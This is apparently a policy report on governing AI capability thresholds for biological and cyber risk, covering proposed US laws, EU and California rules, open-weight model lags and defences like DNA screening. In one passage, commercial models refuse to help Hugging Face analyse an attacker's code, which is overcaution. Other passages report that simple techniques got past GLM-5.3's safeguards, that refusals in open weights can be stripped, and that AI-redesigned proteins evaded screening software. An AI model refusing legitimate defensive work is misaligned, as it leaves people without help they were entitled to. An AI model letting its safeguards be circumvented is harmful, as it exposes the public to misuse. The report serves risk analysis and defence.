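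In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose that the US director of national intelligence watch for signs that AI abilities are nearing dangerous levels. Officials would tie those signs to responses agreed in advance, such as tighter export controls. An emergency council of outside experts with security clearances would meet whenever an incident passed a set severity level. In biology, the early signs would help more than the council because the first severe incident could be an outbreak.

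### Proposals that change who decides

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes that the government define the safety results it wants and license private auditors to enforce them. This would bring in expertise faster than an agency could hire it. But if companies choose and pay their auditors, they will probably prefer lenient ones.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a law that would require companies to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models, and publish a review. The framework also suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high.

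Anthropic's proposed law would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency would review these criteria at least once every year. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on a model's abilities might then make sense.

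Anthropic offers several options for when an agency could block a dangerous model. Under one, the agency could act if a company skipped its reports, if the company's evaluator lacked enough time, access or independence, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. Another option, meant to prevent abuse, would forbid the agency to rely on its own assessment of the risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary orders like the one Anthropic had good reason to fear in June. It would also prevent officials from acting on secret intelligence about an attacker if neither the company nor the evaluator had found the danger.

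*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is the proposal closest to a true hazard scale. The document is unsigned, and a newsletter from the news outlet NOTUS carried it on 17 November. It would have US standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies publish hazard levels, and the safeguards each level requires, within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, as examiners do at large banks. A separate section on liability concerns AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, so it would do little about a chatbot that helped a civilian make a weapon.

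The document takes its levels from the energy department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear comparison is useful because officials consider how much harm a facility could do if its protections failed, and a misuse threshold likewise concerns what a model could do without its safeguards. But officials can start by measuring how much radioactive material a facility holds, while nobody can measure a model's uplift so directly. The agencies could write sensible levels in six months, but they would still disagree about which models belonged in each.

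Several bills in Congress would also give officials a larger role. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three whose sponsors released or revised them in recent weeks:

- The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before release.
- The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards.
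- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, require models to meet government standards, and let the commerce secretary block a release.

The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one sponsor describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but most of the other rules would not take effect for 18 months. That is a long time for this technology, given that OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months.

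Some other drafts would weaken state laws already in force. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted both a federal power to block models and an override of state AI laws. A House draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress passed such an override without strong federal rules, it could end companies' legal duty under SB 53 to follow their own thresholds.

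| Proposal | What triggers a response | What happens next | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panjabi | Evidence that a specific barrier to biological harm is falling | Outside testing, tracing or wider DNA screening | Officials, by agreement in advance |
| Berke and colleagues | A biological tool gains a listed hazardous ability | The policy response matched to that ability | Public and private decision-makers |
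| Rosen and Covino | Warning signs, or an incident above a set severity | Tighter controls, or an emergency council | Intelligence officials and other agencies |
| Belfer Center | A frontier model needs auditing | Enforcement of required safety results | Licensed private auditors |
| Anthropic | Large scale brings duties; missing checks or high remaining risk brings penalties | Fines or limits on release | An agency, perhaps through the courts |
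| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | The model's hazard level | Safeguards set for that level | Federal agencies and their examiners |
| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet federal standards, or immediate danger | Penalties or an order to stop | Commerce Department |

### One doubtful model under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company with $20 billion in annual revenue releases a new model in Europe and California. Training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The company announces that the model meets CB-1 and might meet CB-2. The public gets a version with strong biology classifiers, and vetted laboratories get one with fewer.

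| On the day of release | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | November hazard framework, if adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must have done | Assessed the risk and judged it acceptable | Published its framework and a summary of its risk assessments | Put in place the safeguards for the model's level |
| Who can see the evidence on CB-2 | AI Office, in the company's report | The public, in summary | Federal examiners, in full |
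| What the doubt about CB-2 changes | The company must allow a safety margin | Nothing, unless the company's framework provides for doubt | Possibly the model's level |
| Whether officials can stop the release that day | Not without first establishing grounds | No power under this law | Not specified |

The rules differ most in what they require when a company says its model might have crossed a threshold. In California, the company must do what its framework requires after a CB-2 crossing only if it decides that the model has crossed, so a company that says only that the model "might" have crossed has probably complied. Under the EU's Code, the company must leave a margin for uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that decision, but it will usually do so after the model is on sale. A company that supplies an interim report at release can submit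 the full report up to 15 working days later.

The November framework would give officials the earliest view of the test results, since examiners would watch the CB-2 tests as they happened. But it doesn't explain how to assign a level when the evidence is mixed, so the company and the examiners could disagree on the first day about which level the same results support. A law could settle this in advance by treating the model as CB-2 for inexpensive duties, such as notifying officials and arranging an outside review, until someone had ruled the ability out. It could require stronger evidence before officials could keep the model from vetted vaccine laboratories.

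None of the three would guarantee that the government tests the model before it goes on sale. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government tests of models at the true frontier before release.

### Why some people oppose fixed levels

A common objection is that the levels would soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute prefers mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The record supports this worry for tests and computing limits. Developers have retired several biology tests within a few years, and a limit of 10²⁵ calculations may cover too many models or too few as training methods improve.

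Hazard levels may go out of date more slowly than the tests and safeguards tied to them. American laboratories have used the same four biosafety levels since the 1980s, while scientists have kept assigning new organisms to them and revising the precautions. A level defined as "helps a person with basic training make a known weapon" could last just as long. A law could fix that definition and let an agency update the tests and safeguards every year, as Anthropic proposes for its criteria. The agency would need some protection from political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at CAISI, the obvious body to do this work, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

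Small companies object that compliance would take a larger share of their revenue. A hypothetical cost of $10 million a year would be 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. Large developers can also influence rules that their smaller rivals then struggle to follow, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published proposals for regulation.

Current laws limit the burden on smaller firms by exempting them from many duties. But this means a company with $400 million in revenue could release a CB-2 model without publishing the framework that California requires of larger firms. A threshold based on a model's abilities is fairer to most small companies, because few of them build anything that could reach it. For those that do, the government could offer a free first test and require the expensive work only if the result was worrying. Some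 small firms would still face costs that a large one would barely notice. That is hard to avoid, because a small company's model could help someone make an equally dangerous pathogen.

The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer because a strict American law would not bind a Chinese developer that sold nothing in the American market. The Belfer Center also warns that excessive regulation could cost the United States its lead. In May, Rosen and Covino estimated that China was seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and the gap may have narrowed since. If the gap is that small, restrictions on American models alone would make an attacker wait only months for a Chinese equivalent.

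Those months still have some value, particularly if governments use them to prepare. National rules can also reach foreign companies through their customers, as the EU's do when a developer sells in Europe. The Belfer Center wants the United States to establish its own safeguards first and then extend them through treaties. China may be readier to discuss this than the objection implies. In September its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix on how to grade AI risks. The framework is guidance and does not show that Chinese companies will hold back a dangerous model, but it gives negotiators a Chinese scale to compare with their own. The United States would be better placed to propose a shared scale if it had already applied that scale to Anthropic and OpenAI.

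## Open-weight models and defences that do not depend on access

Developers can control access to a dangerous ability only while few of them have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company with such a model has an independent 95% chance of keeping it from a particular attacker. The chance that they all succeed is 86% with three companies and 36% with twenty. A single open-weight release makes these odds irrelevant, because the attacker can download the model and run it unmonitored, even if the vetting and classifiers at a company like Anthropic work as well as ever.

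### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

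Other groups get different answers, partly because they use different tests:

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
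| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the source of the latest cybersecurity figure (October), finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than in general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) implies the reverse, so a difference of two months should not be given much weight. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cyber gap at six to ten months through most of 2025.

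Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for biology. SecureBio's figure of about four months refers to general ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the nonprofit SaferAI, which put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, but this is a rough estimate for a single model. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 scored how often and how fully the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct.

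The best indication of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is more than a year old. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. There was almost no lag on that test, though a test that most models do well on will make any gap look small.

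The general figures could also mislead in the other direction. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a widely used index scores Fable 5 with its fallbacks on. These hand virology questions to a weaker model, so an open model that matches Fable on such an index may not match Mythos in virology. CAISI could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving the same private biology test to a series of old closed models and new open ones.

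A government can also get more warning than the lag suggests, because Raschka counts from the day a closed model goes on sale and the developer knows about its abilities earlier. OpenAI, for example, announced its concern about GPT-6 Astra 27 days before releasing it. A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro also needs a rack of expensive chips, which most people would have to rent, though Epoch AI found in 2025 that frontier performance reached consumer hardware within a year.

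### What open-weight developers do

Moonshot removed cyber material from the text and practice exercises it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions.

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still scored 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, probably because a model that is good at programming can work out a lot about breaking programs. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability",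 which leaves it free to match what closed models can already do.

Filtering training data might work better in biology, where more of the dangerous knowledge consists of specialised facts. In 2025, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and UK AISI trained small models on data from which text on biological threats had been removed. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the removed text, but they could use dangerous information supplied in the conversation. Baptista mentions no biological filtering at Moonshot.

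Another Chinese company, Z.ai, trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. It first gave the model only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it delayed the weights because of the cyber risk. The delay was short, and by 29 September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues had found that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

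In SecureBio's comparison, every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biological prompts. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Better refusals would stop a casual user, but anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove them. A developer therefore has to test the most dangerous version that an attacker could make from the weights. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and concluded that even this copy stayed below the company's High threshold.

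Governments can test an open-weight model in the days before its weights are published. Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test in that window. The test focused on cyber capabilities, but eleven days would also be enough for a set of biology questions and some expert red-teaming.

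### Whether to bar open release above a threshold

The main reason to bar an open release is that nobody can reverse it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 within hours in June. If Moonshot discovered that Kimi could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. An open release also undoes the precautions of other companies, whose customers accept classifiers and vetting partly to keep the same ability out of the wrong hands.

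Supporters of open release reply that defenders need these models too. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, was investigating a live attack on its systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's code, so the company ran a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This is a good argument against clumsy refusals but a somewhat weaker one for open weights, because a working trusted-access programme would have solved the same problem. But these programmes don't cover everyone, and a virologist whom Anthropic will not admit to Mythos because of where she works has no alternative.

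Mozilla's examples of useful open models include a speech model for the Māori language and a phone app that identifies diseased cassava leaves for farmers in East Africa. These benefits are real, but a ban starting at CB-2 would not affect them, because such models are far below that threshold.

The practical objection to a ban on open release is stronger. If the United States alone had imposed one in December 2026, it would have removed Amazon's Ergo but left the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone, so it would not have delayed access to these capabilities. Mozilla writes that the US government debated a ban in the summer and decided against it, and on these numbers it was right to do so.

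A ban would work only if China adopted one too, which is more plausible than it used to be. Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts thought Beijing might tighten its rules. In October, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft concerns cyberattacks, and Baptista's account of it does not explain how it would treat weights that companies post online for anyone to download. But the draft shows that Chinese officials consider some AI abilities too dangerous to export.

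The threshold at which a ban applies matters as much as which countries agree to it. A ban at CB-1 would probably come too late, because Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5.1 had crossed CB-1, and Kimi has already caught up with Fable 5.1 in general ability. A ban at CB-2 would still come before any developer has declared that a model crossed that threshold, and it would cover a danger that China has as much reason to fear as the United States does. Until the two countries agree on a ban, governments can ask developers to test a copy of each model that has been deliberately made harmful, and to wait a few weeks between launching a model and publishing its weights.

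### Specialised tools and the data behind them

Scientists also use AI tools trained on DNA or protein sequences rather than ordinary text. University groups build many of these and publish the weights so that other scientists can check and extend their work. Most cannot hold a conversation, so they are of little use to a beginner, but they matter more for CB-2 because an expert team could use one to design something new.

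Some developers already leave dangerous data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, for example, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But someone with the weights and the missing data can try to restore the knowledge through further training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a way of "locking" the weights of a genomic model so that such training restores less of the missing ability. Attackers who understood the lock still recovered some of that ability, and the review recommends locking only as a supplement to other measures.

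This makes the data itself attractive to control. In early 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that institutions sort biological data into levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Nearly all data would stay open. The strictest levels would cover a narrow class of new measurements that link changes in dangerous viruses to properties such as how easily they spread. Approved scientists could still work with those measurements on secure computers.

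The proposal to restrict data suits specialised tools because they are cheap to train, so hiding one model's weights achieves little if others can train a similar one on public data. Only a few well-equipped laboratories can produce the restricted kind of data, which makes it easier to control than a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But nobody can recall what is already in public databases. During an outbreak, scientists also have to share virus sequences within days, and a badly drafted rule could slow the people trying to stop it. The proposal's best feature is therefore that it covers only a narrow class of data, and officials would have to resist widening that class after every scare.

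### Defences outside the model

#### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from a design needs physical DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. A careful supplier compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. These checks apply whether the customer got the idea from Mythos, Kimi or a textbook.

AI can also help people get past the checks. In October 2025, Microsoft scientists and their colleagues reported in *Science* that some screening software missed dangerous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Before publishing, they worked privately with the software's makers on an update, which caught on average about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

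US rules on screening DNA synthesis orders have been unsettled since 2025. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. That requirement had just taken effect when President Trump ordered officials, in May 2025, to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed without a replacement, although the administration's AI plan of July 2025 promised to enforce screening rather than rely on suppliers' assurances. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in early 2026, would require suppliers themselves to screen.

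It matters whether a duty falls on buyers or suppliers. An attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so a rule for grant holders works mainly by giving suppliers a commercial reason to screen everyone. A supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore the rule. As with safeguards on models, an attacker will look for the least careful company, but this weakness is easier to fix in screening because people cannot download DNA.

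#### Disease surveillance

To catch an outbreak early, laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from air travellers and look for anything spreading fast. Unlike an ordinary test, this can detect a pathogen nobody has seen before.

Suppose that infections double every five days. One monitoring system detects the pathogen when 1 person in 100 has caught it, and a more sensitive system detects it at 1 in 1,000. A tenfold difference is log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, so with the more sensitive system officials would have about 17 days' more warning and face an outbreak a tenth of the size. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists AI-assisted surveillance among its priorities, though the software is probably easier to provide than the samples, which somebody has to collect every week, for years, in places with no outbreak.

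#### Vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer in a US trial received a vaccine 65 days later, and Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine 326 days after the sequence was published. The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. Designing a vaccine is already fast, so most of the time goes on trials and manufacturing, which a better AI model cannot speed up nearly as much as design.

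#### Finding and fixing software flaws

Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to defenders helped them find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, but fixing those flaws has been much slower. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed, though the ledger may lag behind the repairs.

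Maintainers with enough staff can do far better, as Mozilla did with Firefox. But many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who may have received more reports this year than in the previous ten years.

Publishing a software fix can help attackers for a while. Firefox's developers publish changes to the code before users receive the update, and Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such changes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that a patch protects people only once they have installed it. Developers of popular software could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

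### What three to seven months can buy

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* also warns against treating the lag between closed and open models as the time until an attack. Attackers need time to adopt a new model, and defenders need time to put protections in place. A simple way to combine these is

margin = *L* + *A* − *D*

where *L* is the lag before an equally capable open model appears, *A* is the time an attacker then needs, and *D* is the time defenders need, counting from the closed model's release. A positive margin means that the defence is ready first.

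The numbers in these examples are invented but reasonable. For a browser that updates itself, if *L* is six months, *A* is two weeks and *D* is three months, defenders finish three and a half months early. For hospital equipment that takes two years to update, they finish seventeen and a half months late. In biology, *A* is probably longer because the attacker still has to do the laboratory work. If *L* is four months and *A* is a year, a defence that takes six months is ready ten months early, and one that takes three years is twenty months late. Nobody has measured *L* or *A* for biology, so a cautious government should assume *A* is short and try to have defences ready within *L* alone.

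| Defence | Possible in three to seven months | Takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | Serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud services | Industrial equipment, medical devices, abandoned software |
| Screening DNA orders | Updating existing screening software; a new condition on federal grants | A law covering every supplier, with inspections; agreements with other countries |
| Disease surveillance | More frequent samples at existing airports and sewage plants | A national network with trained staff |
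| Vaccines | A design and early trials for a known virus | Full trials, factories and billions of doses |
| Protective equipment | Buying masks that manufacturers already make | New factories and large stockpiles |

The defences in the middle column mostly improve existing systems. A government that already monitors sewage could double its sampling in a few months, but one without a programme would spend those months hiring. Vaccines are harder still, because when a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold, there is no pathogen yet to design one for.

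Some people conclude from the short lag that a crossing is mainly a signal to prepare, and that restricting the model matters little. Experience in cybersecurity partly supports this view. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. In those months defenders found thousands of flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, which would not have happened with a general release in April. But maintainers could only partly use the extra time, and funding them would probably have done more good than another month of delay.

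The view is mostly right about CB-1 in biology. Anthropic first applied its stricter protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. If open-weight models were seven months behind in biology, they would have reached Opus 4's level by the end of that year. Keeping today's CB-1 models behind classifiers may still be worthwhile, because they are much better than Opus 4. But governments should assume that people who want to make a known weapon can already get roughly Opus 4's level of help from a model nobody controls. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that this help was modest.

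The view is much less convincing for CB-2. No developer has declared that a model has crossed that threshold, screening software is weakest against new designs, and nobody will have a vaccine ready for a pathogen that does not yet exist. For the first few months after a CB-2 crossing, restricting the model might be the only defence that works. Governments should prepare the other defences before the crossing, because almost everything in the table's last column takes longer to put in place than the restriction would last.

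Preparing early also wastes little if the model turns out to be harmless, because a monitoring network will still be useful in the next natural outbreak. A government that started preparing when Anthropic first tightened its protections would have had nineteen months by now, enough time to pass a screening law and set up much of the network.
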